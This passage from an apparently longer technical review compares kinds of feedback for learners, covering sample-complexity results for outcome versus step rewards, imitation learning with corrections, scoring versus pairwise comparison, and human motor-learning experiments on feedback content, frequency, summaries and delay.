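"Polynomial in the horizon" can still mean a lot of data. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out the price more exactly. To come within ε of the best policy, a learner with outcome scores needs on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts, against a known minimum of order H³/ε² with step rewards. Comparisons have the same leading dependence on H as scores. (Ren and Xie let the total reward grow with the number of steps, whereas Jia and colleagues cap it at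 1. On Ren and Xie's scale, the earlier bound grows as H⁵.)

These results count attempts, not labels, so the extra factor of H doesn't by itself make step rewards the better choice. A trainer who marks every step of a 20-step attempt gives 20 marks, as many as she would give by scoring 20 whole attempts. If every mark took her the same time, the extra factor would roughly disappear. In practice it may not, since she has to watch a whole attempt before she can score it, and the learner has to produce 20 attempts instead of one. The theorem alone can't settle which kind of feedback takes less time and effort overall, because that depends on how much each mark and each attempt requires.

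The assumption that a score is a sum matters much more. Ren and Xie also studied pass/fail marks, where an attempt passes only if every step succeeds. They constructed tasks where, even with good coverage of single actions, any offline learner needs a number of attempts that grows as 2^H, where H is the number of steps. With 20 steps, the learner needs more than 260,000 attempts to be guaranteed to get within an eighth of the best possible success rate. The robot with the pass/fail mark has the same problem, because nearly every record is a "fail" and doesn't show how close the attempt came.

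Language models are an awkward case, although they motivate the paper by Jia and colleagues. If each word is an action, the situation is the whole text so far. Two different openings never lead to the same situation, so good coverage of single actions requires good coverage of whole texts, and the theorem's main advantage disappears. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a method that trains language models directly on comparisons, and suggest that their bounds are more useful in settings such as robotics. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) studies tasks where coverage gets exponentially worse with each added step, and works out how long a task can be before outcome supervision is no longer enough. (Experiments that judge language models' steps or answers come later.)

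The theorem also doesn't cover exploration, because it assumes the records already exist. Chen and colleagues studied a learner that collects its own attempts. If some fixed mixture of experience could cover everything its policies might do, learning from outcome scores takes at most about H times as many attempts as learning from step rewards. But they also constructed two-step tasks where the number of attempts needed grows with the square of the number of features that determine the reward if the learner gets step rewards, and exponentially if it gets only outcome scores. A learner that first fits a reward model and then uses it to explore can also get stuck, because a mistaken model may keep leading it to places where it gathers no useful data. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating rewards and future prospects together.

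### Making step rewards out of outcomes

Developers can also generate step rewards automatically by having an existing policy finish the task many times from a given step and recording how often it succeeds. An action's *Q-value* is the expected result of taking that action and then following the policy. Its *advantage* is the Q-value minus the expected result of following the policy from the same situation, so it measures whether the action made things better or worse.

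Jia and colleagues prove that a learner can safely use any policy's advantages, but not its Q-values, as step rewards. A small example shows why. The delivery robot can take two corridors. Corridor X ends at a fork where turning left always reaches the door, but under its present policy the robot guesses, so it succeeds half the time. Corridor Y ends at a sticking door that opens 80% of the time whatever the robot does. The present policy always takes Y.

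| Step | X, then left: Q-value | X, then left: advantage | Y: Q-value | Y: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the corridor | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Drive to the end | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Final move | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0 |

The best plan is to take X and turn left, which always delivers the parcel. A robot that adds up Q-values chooses Y instead, because good prospects add to its total at every step. Advantages count only changes in those prospects, so their total for X is 0.2, the improvement from an 80% to a 100% chance of delivery.

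Advantages always add up in this way. On average, their sum over an attempt equals the new policy's result minus the old policy's, and the old policy's result is fixed. Advantages are a case of potential shaping, with the old policy's expected success in each situation as the credit. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states the general condition that whatever action is best for the *cumulative* step reward must also be best for the outcome, which a step score can fail to meet even if it looks sensible by itself.

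### Corrections and the problem of drift

Naming the right action at every step had the highest ceiling in the table above, but accurate action labels can mislead the learner too. The problem can arise when a robot drives, because its mistakes change what it sees next. It doesn't appear in parcel sorting, where the next parcel is the same whatever the robot did with the last one.

In *behaviour cloning*, a learner trains on an expert's recorded actions in the situations the expert met. Suppose the robot learns from the trainer's own driving and picks the wrong action in 1% of the situations she visited. On a 100-step route, it may average more than one mistake, because a mistake can put it in a situation she never visited. After clipping a corner, for example, it may face a wall at an angle she never showed it. It has no label for that situation, so it may make another mistake and drift further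 from her route.

Let ε be the error rate on the expert's situations and T the number of steps. If the error rate is the same at every step, the chance that the first mistake comes at any given step is at most ε. In the worst case, everything from that step on goes wrong. Adding up the possible losses gives

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this is about 50 bad steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the more general bound T²ε, which also covers errors concentrated in the early steps. Here it equals 100, the total number of steps, so it rules out nothing. These are worst cases, but the problem also appears in an example the paper cites, where a learner predicts a sequence from its own previous outputs. The exact formula for that example gives about 29 expected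 mistakes with the same ε and T.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is *DAgger* (Dataset Aggregation). In each of many rounds, the learner drives, the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the labels collected so far. The labels are the same kind as before, but they now cover situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to.

The error then grows more slowly, as can be seen from a route where the learner drives the first part and the expert drives the rest. Extending the learner's part by one step raises the expected loss by at most u × (the chance of a mistake at that step), where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Over the whole route, these increases add up to at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the *learner* encounters.

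| Steps | Cloning, worst case with even errors | Corrections, u = 1 | Corrections, u = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 50 | 12.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 1 | 5 |

*(Expected extra cost with ε = 0.01, counting each bad step as 1.)*

The gain depends on whether the robot can recover from a mistake. If it can fall down a stairwell, one mistake may ruin the rest of the route, in which case u is close to T and the bound for corrections is also quadratic. The comparison also assumes a 1% error rate in both cases, though the situations the learner gets into may be more varied and harder to get right. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that DAgger's bounds assume the learner can achieve a low error in those situations, and that labelling every situation takes a lot of expert effort.

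Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenge the contrast more directly. They hold the number of demonstrations fixed instead of the error rate per step. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the learner uses one rule for the whole route. If training uses the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises the learner for giving the expert's action a low probability, the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere on the route falls as demonstrations are added and doesn't grow with T. A departure adds at most T to the loss, so the expected loss grows linearly with T, even without corrections. They also prove that corrections can't improve on this in general without further assumptions. In tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, with rewards scaled for task length, the clone did no worse relative to the expert on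 longer tasks.

However, Foster and colleagues count whole trajectories, even though labelling every step of a 100-step drive is far more work than labelling a single step. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts labelled situations instead, and proves that correcting the learner in situations it reaches itself can beat cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, a clone's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look easy to control. With discrete actions, such as words, it grows at most polynomially. The case for correcting a learner on its own mistakes is therefore probably stronger for robots than for language models.

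### When comparing beats scoring

Scores may be less informative than comparisons, even though a score from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits and a comparison only one. Anyone with two scores can work out which item is better, but the result is equivalent to a direct comparison only if people compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. They seem not to, according to *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014).

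They gave seven tasks to 100 online workers each. Some workers scored items and others compared pairs, and the researchers then turned the scores into comparisons. These are the revised figures from a longer version of the work, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015):

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
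| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of misspellings | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of images* | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines* | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

*\*These tasks have no correct answer, so "error" is how often workers disagreed.*

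Comparisons were more accurate in most of the tasks and faster in all of them. To find out when that makes up for their lower ceiling, Shah and colleagues modelled a score as the item's true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison shows only which of two items is better, after noise with standard deviation σ_o has blurred the difference. With d items and n judgements, the average squared error per item is

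- for scores, σ_c² × d/n;
- for comparisons, σ_o² × d/n times a factor between 0.0008κ and 5/κ².

Here κ is at most ¼, and it shrinks when the items differ greatly in quality relative to the noise, because the answers become predictable and carry little information.

Since d/n appears in both formulas, the choice between scores and comparisons doesn't depend on how many items or judgements there are, as long as there are enough judgements for the formulas to apply. Comparisons are better when their noise is low enough relative to the noise in scores, but the formulas are too loose to locate the exact boundary, which the longer paper leaves open. Even with κ at its maximum, they guarantee that comparisons are better only if scores are about nine times as noisy, and that scores are better only if comparisons are about seventy times as noisy.

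The researchers repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the true values from their answers. For distances, comparisons about halved the squared error, from 0.330 to 0.168. For piano notes the error fell less, from 0.508 to 0.444, and for misspellings the two methods had almost the same error. Comparisons put the items in a more accurate order in all three tasks.

Shah and colleagues suggest trying both scoring and comparing on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise before choosing. When the learner has to discover the trainer's own preferences, one could instead check how often the trainer contradicts herself when judging the same items again, although this would miss any bias she repeats. In the tagline task, the closest of the seven to judging taste, comparing produced slightly more disagreement than scoring.

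## Experiments on people learning movements: what the feedback says

A right/wrong mark carries at most one bit of information, while a measured error can carry several. In 1932, Trowbridge and Cason tested whether people learn more from measured errors by asking blindfolded people to draw a three-inch line, according to Hanover College's *Motor Learning and Knowledge of Results*, a set of lecture slides. Some people received no feedback, some heard only whether the line was correct, and some heard the direction and size of their error in eighths of an inch.

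"Three-eighths too long" adds the direction and size of the error to "wrong." An experiment with these three groups can't show which of the two matters. Finding out would take another group that hears the direction but not the size.

### Measured error, direction, and hit or miss

St. Germain, McKay and colleagues (2022) included such a group in *Exercising choice over feedback schedules during practice is not advantageous*. Participants swung their left forearm out and back without being able to see it. They tried to turn around at exactly 40 degrees, 225 milliseconds after starting. Everyone made 72 practice swings and received feedback about angle and timing on 24 of them. About a day later, they took two tests without feedback, one on the same movement and one with the turning point at 60 degrees.

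| Feedback | Example | People | Better than before practice, a day later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed error | "−18.4" (degrees) | 76 | Yes |
| Direction only | "Too far" | 76 | Yes |
| Hit or miss | "Miss" | 76 | No |

(Half the people in each row chose which swings to get feedback on, which made no detectable difference.)

Knowing only the direction of their error seems to have been enough for people to learn. Those who heard only "too far" or "too short" felt less competent than those who saw their exact error, but St. Germain and colleagues found no sign that they learned less. Both groups also improved on a 60-degree movement they had never practised.

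People who heard "hit" or "miss" didn't improve at all, even during practice. But a "hit" required exactly 40 degrees or exactly 225 milliseconds. In about 5,470 practice swings, the 76 people in this group hit the angle 6 times and the timing 24 times. At those rates, a message about the angle carries about 0.01 bits and one about the timing about 0.04 bits, so all 24 pairs of messages together carry about 1.3 bits. "Too far" or "too short" can carry up to one bit per message, or up to 48 bits over the same 24 pairs.

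The 152 people in the other two rows did learn, but they hit the exact angle only 10 times in about 10,900 swings. So someone who had improved a great deal would still have heard "miss" almost every time.

So the experiment shows that people learn nothing from a mark that almost never changes. We can conclude little from it about pass/fail marks with a reachable standard. The parcel-sorting robot had the same problem when it passed only if all 20 parcels were in the right bins. St. Germain and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion was strict, and suggest that hit-or-miss feedback may work better with a margin for error or with more practice. They also ran the hit-or-miss groups as a separate experiment with new participants, so people weren't randomly assigned to the different kinds of message.

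### Learning from errors and learning from rewards

In *error-based learning*, a learner compares where a movement went with where she expected it to go, and corrects for the difference. In *reward-based learning*, she knows only how well the movement succeeded. She can't tell from a failure which way to correct, so she has to vary her movements and repeat the ones that work.

*Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation* (Izawa and Shadmehr, 2011) compared the two. People held the handle of a robotic arm, hidden under a screen, and tried to move their hand quickly through a target 10 centimetres away. A cursor represented the hand, but the computer rotated the cursor's path by one more degree every 40 attempts, up to 8 degrees. To keep hitting the target, people eventually had to reach 8 degrees to the other side. Seven people saw the cursor and saw the target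 explode when they hit it. Seven others saw only the explosions.

By the end, people who saw the cursor had shifted their reach by an average of 7.63 degrees, and people who saw only explosions by 7.49 degrees. With seven people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but people clearly can learn a movement from success and failure alone.

The task was much easier than in St. Germain and colleagues' experiment. The target was 6 degrees wide and the rotation grew by one degree at a time, so someone who had been hitting the middle would still hit the target after the next step. People who saw only explosions succeeded on 76% of their attempts, and at that rate a pass/fail mark carries about 0.8 bits. They also received feedback on each of about 500 attempts, while the forearm swingers received it about 24 times. The gradual rotation probably helped. *Interference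 and Shaping in Sensorimotor Adaptations with Rewards* (2014) uses a mathematical model of this kind of learning to predict that changing the criterion for reward gradually would speed learning too.

The two groups had learned different things, though. In a second experiment, 27 people practised with a target straight ahead and then reached, without feedback, for targets up to 30 degrees to either side. People who had learned only from explosions carried less of their new aim over to the other targets. They also still knew where their hand was, whereas people who had seen the cursor now felt that their hand was almost 9 degrees to the left of its real position.

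Izawa and Shadmehr's explanation is that sensory errors change the brain's predictions of what a movement will do, while rewards change only which movement a person chooses. Roughly, the group trained with sensory errors had learned that everything was rotated, while the group trained with rewards had learned where to aim for one target. For a trainer who cares about situations her feedback didn't cover, this difference matters more than the equal scores on the practised target.

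Learning that carries over to other situations can also cause errors. In *Explicit learning based on reward prediction error facilitates agile motor adaptations* (2023), people received continuous sensory feedback, a signed error at the end of the movement, or only word of whether they had succeeded. A cue before each attempt warned them of any disturbance and its direction. All three groups ended up making the same movements, but the group told only of success or failure showed smaller *aftereffects*, the errors people keep making after a disturbance has stopped.

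### Scores when people don't know where to aim

The participants who swung their forearms knew exactly where to stop, so they could tell from a signed error what to change. In *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026) gave 120 students a task where the hard part was deciding where to aim.

The students moved their eyes to a horizontal bar, earning points if they landed on one half and losing points if they landed on the other. Both gains and losses grew toward the middle, and the losses were twice as large. Aiming close to the middle therefore earned more points unless the movement strayed across it. The best place to aim depended on how much a person's eye movements scattered, and for most people it was roughly 0.7 to 1.1 degrees from the middle.

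Wolf and colleagues divided the students into six groups of 20. Three groups saw where their eyes had landed and three saw their scores. In each set of three, one group received feedback on every movement, and the other two received summaries of their last 30 movements. When feedback covered every movement, the students who saw scores did better than those who saw landing positions by about one standard deviation, a large difference. When feedback came in summaries, the students who saw scores and those who saw landing positions did not differ reliably.

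Here a score beat information about where the movement went, but this need not contradict St. Germain and colleagues' result, because these scores were far more informative than "miss". The plus or minus sign showed which half of the bar the eye had landed on, and the size of the score showed how close it was to the middle. Someone who knew the rules could work out roughly where her eye had landed, and she also knew how good the landing was. Someone who saw only the landing position had to judge for herself which side of the middle it was on. Wolf and colleagues suggest that this extra step made position feedback harder to use.

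The study did not test learners without feedback, so its results describe only performance while the feedback lasted. Wolf and colleagues expect the advantage of scores to persist, because someone who has found a good place to aim has little reason to abandon it. That is plausible, but in the bimanual coordination experiment described earlier, the ranking reversed as soon as the feedback stopped.

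Even with 300 movements to learn from, people could be slow to act on feedback. In a second block of the experiment, the computer added random errors to the feedback, which made everyone's eye movements look more scattered. People should have responded by aiming further from the middle. They did, but on average they shifted their aim by only about a third of the right amount.

### How often a learner should succeed

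If an attempt passes with probability p, a pass/fail mark carries on average

−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits.

The average information per mark is 1 bit when p is 0.5, and 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits, when p is 0.8. A trainer who sets an easy standard therefore tells the learner less per mark on average, although she may keep the learner happier.

In *Enforcing a high success percentage interferes with reward-based motor learning*, van der Kooij, van Mastrigt and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off with 267 visitors to a science museum, aged 7 to 58. Each visitor drew 80 circles without seeing their hand, to give a cartoon bear a nose of the right size. The bear then looked happy or sad. The right size was twice the average of the visitor's first five circles. Visitors knew that size mattered but had to work out the right size from the bear's face, so their task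 was closer to the delivery robot's than to that of a pitcher who already knows what a strike is.

The computer compared each circle with the visitor's last ten. For one group, the bear was happy if the error was smaller than the median of those ten, which should give about 50% success. For the other group, the error only had to be below the 80th percentile. The success rates were 49% and 72%. A mark carries about 0.86 bits at 72%, so the difference in how much information the two groups' marks carried was smaller than the researchers had planned.

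By the last five circles, visitors with the stricter standard had made 52% of the increase they needed, compared with 40% for visitors with the easier standard. The easier standard didn't make people more motivated. Both groups rated their motivation at 3.8 out of 5, and about 60% of each group chose to keep drawing when they could have stopped.

The amount of information in each mark is probably only part of the explanation. People changed their next circle more after a failure than after a success, and visitors with the stricter standard failed more often and made larger changes after failing. The easier standard was also sometimes misleading, because it typically accepted errors slightly larger than the one people had started with. A visitor could draw a circle smaller than her first ones and still get a happy face.

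The task took about five minutes and had no later test. Both groups were still improving at the end, so the stricter standard may only have made people learn faster, without raising the level they would eventually reach. The results for 102 of the 134 visitors given the stricter standard came from an earlier study, so the two groups could also have differed in other ways.

### Results or technique

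All the feedback so far was about results (KR). A coach can also give feedback on how the learner moved (KP), perhaps most completely with a video. In 1992 Kernodle and Carlton tested this with people learning to throw a ball. Some learned only their results, while others watched replays of their throws with no other help, with cues about what to look at, or with advice about what to change. According to a short account by Todorov, Shadmehr and Bizzi (1997), the replays beat practice alone only when people also received the cues or the advice.

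A beginner watching a replay of her throw doesn't know whether to look at her elbow, her hips or the moment of release. She has to work out which part of the movement affected the result, which is a credit assignment problem. A coach can solve it for her by saying in one sentence which part to work on, even though the replay contains far more information.

Todorov and colleagues taught right-handed people a table tennis shot with the left hand. Each learner watched a screen that showed her own paddle and an expert's, but not the expert's body. She tried to move along with the expert's paddle, so its path was in effect a correction.

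People trained this way for ten minutes hit the real target more often than people who had spent the same time with a coach who pointed out errors, demonstrated the shot and gave them extra balls to hit. Another group followed the same expert path in a version without the ball. They did no better than the coached group, and at first they often missed the real ball completely because they had learned the shape of the stroke but not when to start it.

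A second experiment used a harder shot over three days. The group that trained on the screen scored higher in the last session than the control group, although the control group hit 50% more real balls. This evidence is limited, because only nine people per group entered the analysis and the difference over all sessions was not reliable. In both experiments, Todorov and colleagues excluded people who scored very low after training, which could hide cases where the method failed.

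On the real table, the learners gradually developed their own versions of the expert's stroke, and matching the expert more closely barely improved their chance of hitting the target. The expert's path was a good place to start, but many other strokes would also have worked. A learner who treated every detail of that path as the trainer's intent would have learned some of the expert's personal habits too.

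Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at whether the difficulty of the task matters, in *A Study on the Effects of Different Self‐Controlled Feedback Methods*. First-year students practised either a simple table tennis serve or a harder one with backspin. Some could ask for spoken KP, some for video and some for both. These were their accuracy scores 24 hours later, next to those of control groups without feedback:

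| Feedback | Simple serve | Control | Backspin serve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken KP | 6.7 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Video | 7.2 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Both | 7.9 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 6.4 |

The feedback groups differed statistically significantly from the control groups only on the backspin serve, and Ma and colleagues conclude that feedback does little for lasting skill in simple tasks. The table supports this conclusion only weakly. A half-point gain was significant for video on the backspin serve but not for the combined feedback on the simple serve. The kinds of feedback also differed significantly from each other on both serves, with the combination ahead each time.

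Ma and colleagues also report their methods inconsistently. They give the size of each group as 10 in one place and 20 in another, and they describe the control groups both as receiving no feedback and as receiving it without asking. Because no group received knowledge of results (KR), the study can't show whether comments on technique work better than results. The study's findings do fit with Kernodle and Carlton's finding that video works best when someone explains it.

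The choice of *which* part of a movement to report may matter more than the choice between KR and KP. In *Real-time visual feedback on dynamic postural stability modulates performance and strategy*, Vos, Prins and colleagues (2026) had people stand on one leg on a platform that moved suddenly sideways by 2 centimetres, 192 times in all. During the middle third, four groups watched a bar on a screen, which showed a different quantity for each group:

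- how fast the point of pressure under the foot moved;
- how long the person took to become steady again;
- how far the vertical force on the platform departed from her weight;
- how fast her trunk rotated.

A fifth group had no feedback. Vos and colleagues told people that the bar reflected how much they were moving, but not which quantity it showed. They asked the group shown their time to become steady to keep the bar green, and the other feedback groups to keep it low.

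All four kinds of feedback improved at least one measure while the bar was on the screen. After a five-minute rest and without the bar, only the group that had received trunk feedback still did better on average than the group without feedback. They became steady sooner and moved their trunk, arms and free leg less. This doesn't establish an advantage for KP in general. Trunk rotation is part of a person's technique and time to become steady is a result, but pressure and force also describe how someone balances, and feedback on those left no reliable gain.

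Trunk feedback may not have been the best of the four kinds of feedback. The analysis included only 15 to 20 people per group, too few to compare them directly. Vos and colleagues also made many separate comparisons without adjusting for the chance of a false positive, and two of the four lasting effects only just reached significance. A gain that remains after a five-minute rest may not last until the next day.

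### Which of two attempts was better

No learner in these experiments was told which of two of her own attempts was better. Van der Kooij and colleagues came closest, since the bear looked happy or sad depending on how a visitor's circle ranked against the last ten. But visitors couldn't tell from the face which of their earlier circles they had beaten. Wolf and colleagues' students could compare any two of their attempts, but only because they had a score for each.

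A direct comparison could have helped the museum visitors. Suppose a visitor draws a circle with a radius of 4 centimetres, then one of 5 centimetres, and hears that the second was better. Van der Kooij and colleagues measured error as a ratio, so the right radius must be above √(4 × 5), or about 4.5 centimetres. The visitor now knows that her first circle was too small, whereas from a sad face she would have learned only that it was wrong. A comparison can give a direction to a learner who can sense how her two attempts differed, and direction alone was enough for St. Germain and colleagues' participants to improve.

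This works because circles differ in only one way that matters. Two throws can differ in grip, speed, angle and moment of release, so a thrower who hears "the second was better" doesn't learn which changes to keep.

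## Experiments on people learning movements: when and how often feedback comes

A coach teaching someone to throw has to decide whether to comment on every throw, on every fifth, or only at the end of the session. Early research favoured commenting as often and as soon as possible. From the 1960s on, though, a few experiments added a later test without feedback, and people who had received less feedback tended to do better on it. Those results led to the *guidance hypothesis*, that learners come to depend on frequent feedback, and convinced many researchers of it. But the early experiments don't settle whether the hypothesis is true, and later analyses that pooled many studies, covered in the next section, have cast doubt on the effect of frequency.

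### How the hypothesis arose

Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007), following a 1984 review, define *absolute frequency* as the number of times a learner receives knowledge of results (KR) and *relative frequency* as that number divided by the number of attempts. A thrower who is told the results of 10 of her 50 throws has an absolute frequency of 10 and a relative frequency of 20%.

In 1958, Bilodeau and Bilodeau found that people's improvement at a simple positioning movement depended on how many times they were told their results, regardless of the proportion of attempts that received feedback. This suggested that attempts without feedback don't help people learn. But Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, a report for the US Army, point out that Bilodeau and Bilodeau measured accuracy only during practice.

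In 1962, Lavery also tested people on later days. One group heard each result immediately, one saw its results only after every 20 attempts, and one got both. The summary-only group did much worse in practice but kept its accuracy on the later tests, while the other two lost much of theirs and fell behind. The group that got both saw the same summaries as the summary-only group, so its only disadvantage was that it also heard each result immediately.

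Around 1980, two other teams found a similar reversal for relative frequency, the share of movements that are followed by a result. Everyone received 10 results, but some people made 10 movements and others made 100. Those who received a result for only one movement in ten were less accurate at any given point in practice but more accurate on a later day. They had also practised ten times as much, which could explain the difference on its own.

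In 1984, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed the experiments on feedback with the distinction between learning and performance in mind. Almost none had tested people after the feedback stopped, and the few that had mostly found that less feedback was better. The Army had a practical interest in the question because an instructor on a rifle range can report the result of every shot, but a soldier in dust, smoke or poor light often can't see whether she has hit anything.

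### Why less feedback might teach more

According to the hypothesis, feedback guides a learner toward the right movement. This guidance helps her as long as she uses it to reduce her errors, but hurts her if she comes to rely on it. Researchers have proposed several ways this harm could arise.

Feedback may become part of the task, so that removing it changes what the learner has to do. It may also lead her to neglect her own senses. A learner who expects to be told exactly how late she was has little reason to notice how the movement felt, so she may not learn to detect her errors without help.

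A third possibility is that she corrects too much. Suppose she already aims for the right time, and her movements scatter around it at random with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds. If she hears that she was 40 milliseconds late, the best response is to change nothing. If she aims 40 milliseconds earlier instead, she carries the random error of one movement into the next. Each error is then the difference between two random errors, and the standard deviation rises to √2 × 30, or about 42 milliseconds. If she waits for 15 results and corrects by their average, it rises only to √(1 + 1/15) × 30, or about 31 milliseconds.

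Neglecting her own senses harms a learner only if they give her useful information, as they do when she knows the goal of her movement. The delivery robot doesn't know its goal, so less feedback only leaves it with less evidence of what its trainer wants.

### Every attempt or every third

Schmidt and Shapiro tried to repeat the frequency result with equal amounts of practice. Forty-eight students pushed a slide along an 84-centimetre track, reversing direction twice, and tried to take exactly 550 milliseconds. One group made 102 movements and heard its time after each. Another made 102 movements and heard its time after every third, which came to 34 results. A control group made only 34 movements and heard its time after each.

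Students who heard every third result made somewhat larger errors during practice. Two days later, without feedback, they made slightly smaller errors than the others, but the difference was well within what chance would produce. Schmidt and Shapiro write of "only weak support" for the hypothesis in their discussion of the experiment, but in the report's summary they write that a lower relative frequency "results in superior retention". This experiment doesn't support that claim. It was probably too small to show much either way, since even students who had made 102 movements did not differ reliably after two days from those who had made 34.

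Carolee Winstein, a doctoral student in the same laboratory, studied the question with a more complicated lever movement. Schmidt and Bjork describe the experiments, which she and Schmidt published in 1990. One group received feedback on every attempt. The other group received *faded* feedback, which came after every attempt at first and then less and less often, covering half the attempts overall. The two groups did about equally well in practice, but the group with faded feedback did better on the later tests, by a wider margin after two days than after ten minutes.

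In one of these experiments, everyone received feedback after every attempt in the later test, and the group whose feedback had been faded during practice still did better. If constant feedback did harm only because people missed it afterwards, giving it to them again in the test should have removed the disadvantage. The harm therefore seems to come from what people learned, or failed to learn, during practice. The effect may also extend beyond movement. Schmidt and Bjork cite work by Schooler and Anderson in which people learning the programming language LISP with less feedback did worse in practice but remembered more later.

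Winstein and Schmidt gave feedback less often than usual and concentrated it at the start, so their result doesn't show whether the fading itself helped. Chen's *High Contextual Interference and Reduced Frequency* tested frequency and fading separately in a task where people had to time a response to a varying stimulus. People who received evenly spaced feedback on 30% of attempts tended to do better on the later test than people who received the same amount on a fading schedule, and better than people who received evenly spaced feedback on 70% of attempts. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the result doesn't support fading.

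A trainer can also give too little feedback. Williams (1992), in *Generalizability of the Guidance Hypothesis to a Brief Acquisition Phase*, gave people five attempts at a movement that should take 500 milliseconds. Two days later, people who heard three of their five results were off by an average of 37 milliseconds. Those who heard all five were off by 122, and the two groups who heard only one were off by 151 and 213. With so little practice, the differences weren't statistically significant, but they are consistent with the idea that beginners need some guidance before they can benefit from doing without it.

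### Summaries of several attempts

The clearest reversal in the Army report comes from an experiment on summaries. Seventy-two students made the same kind of movement with the slide, aiming for 1,000 milliseconds. The experimenter showed them a graph of their times after every attempt or after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts, depending on their group. Everyone eventually saw all their results, so the groups differed only in how long they waited and how many results they saw at once.

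| Attempts per graph | Bias in practice | Scatter in practice | Bias two days later | Scatter two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.3 | 30.8 | 50.6 | 24 |
| 5 | 31.8 | 26.6 | In between | 21 |
| 10 | 48.4 | 28.5 | In between | 21 |
| 15 | 52.1 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 21 |

*(All figures are in milliseconds. Bias is the distance between a student's average time and the goal, and scatter is the standard deviation around her own average.)*

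The students who saw a graph after every attempt had less than half the bias of the 15-attempt group during practice, and about twice as much two days later. (Schmidt and Shapiro attach the figures 50.6 and 25.6 to the opposite groups, but this contradicts the rest of their own sentence and everything they conclude from it.)

Schmidt, Young and colleagues (1989) report the same pattern in what appears to be the published version of this experiment. The longest summaries led to the most accurate movements on the later test. The researchers had instead expected a middle length to work best, since the guidance hypothesis also implies that a very long summary gives too little guidance.

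The table also helps distinguish the proposed mechanisms. Overcorrection should make attempts scatter more. During practice, the students who saw a graph after every attempt did scatter most, but only about 18% more than those who saw one after every 15, a difference that wasn't reliable and was far below the 41% that full correction would add. Two days later, the groups differed almost entirely in bias. Students who had seen a graph after every attempt or every five tended to move further from the goal as the test went on, while those who had seen one after every 15 tended to move closer. Schmidt and Shapiro suggest that the first two groups were drifting without noticing, which fits the idea that they had never learned to judge their own errors.

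A similar drift had already appeared in a test ten minutes after practice, where students who had seen a graph after every attempt or every five tended to get worse and the others tended to improve. But the groups' average biases did not yet differ reliably, so a researcher who looked only at those averages would have missed the effect. Schmidt and Shapiro raise the possibility that long summaries protected people against forgetting without teaching them more in the first place. That distinction doesn't matter to a trainer who cares about performance next week.

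Williams describes an experiment by Marsh, a researcher in the same laboratory, in which people made only 15 attempts. Those who saw a single summary of all 15 at the end did best two days later. In Williams's own five-attempt experiment, people who received a single message tended to do badly, but that message contained only one result. How often a trainer speaks and how much she says are separate choices, and a learner may need few messages as long as each covers many attempts.

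### Feedback the instant a movement ends

A short pause before feedback should help learners if they need time to notice how a movement felt. Earlier research, including an experiment that compared no delay with a 20-second delay, had found that delay made no difference to learning. But Williams points out that even "immediate" feedback in those experiments came only after the experimenter had written down the score and passed it on, so every learner had some pause.

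In 1990, Swinnen and three colleagues removed that pause. People slid a lever and read their score off a clock, either the moment they finished or 8 seconds later. Those who waited learned more, and their advantage was more noticeable after a long interval than soon after practice. What a learner does during the pause also seems to matter. People learned less when Shea and Upton had them fill it with a similar movement to a different target.

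Researchers have also asked learners to judge their own errors. In a 1978 experiment by Hogan and Yanowitz, people who guessed their error before hearing it stayed almost as accurate once the feedback stopped, while people who hadn't guessed became much less accurate. But the guessers kept guessing during the test, so guessing may have helped them only while they were doing it. Schmidt and Shapiro therefore varied guessing separately in practice and in the test, with 64 students. Guessing made no reliable difference during practice, and ten minutes later the students who had guessed in practice were, if anything, slightly less accurate. Schmidt and Shapiro still see some support in their work for a link between judging one's errors and retention, but on this evidence, telling learners to judge their own errors isn't enough to produce a benefit.

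### Guiding the hand and pushing it off course

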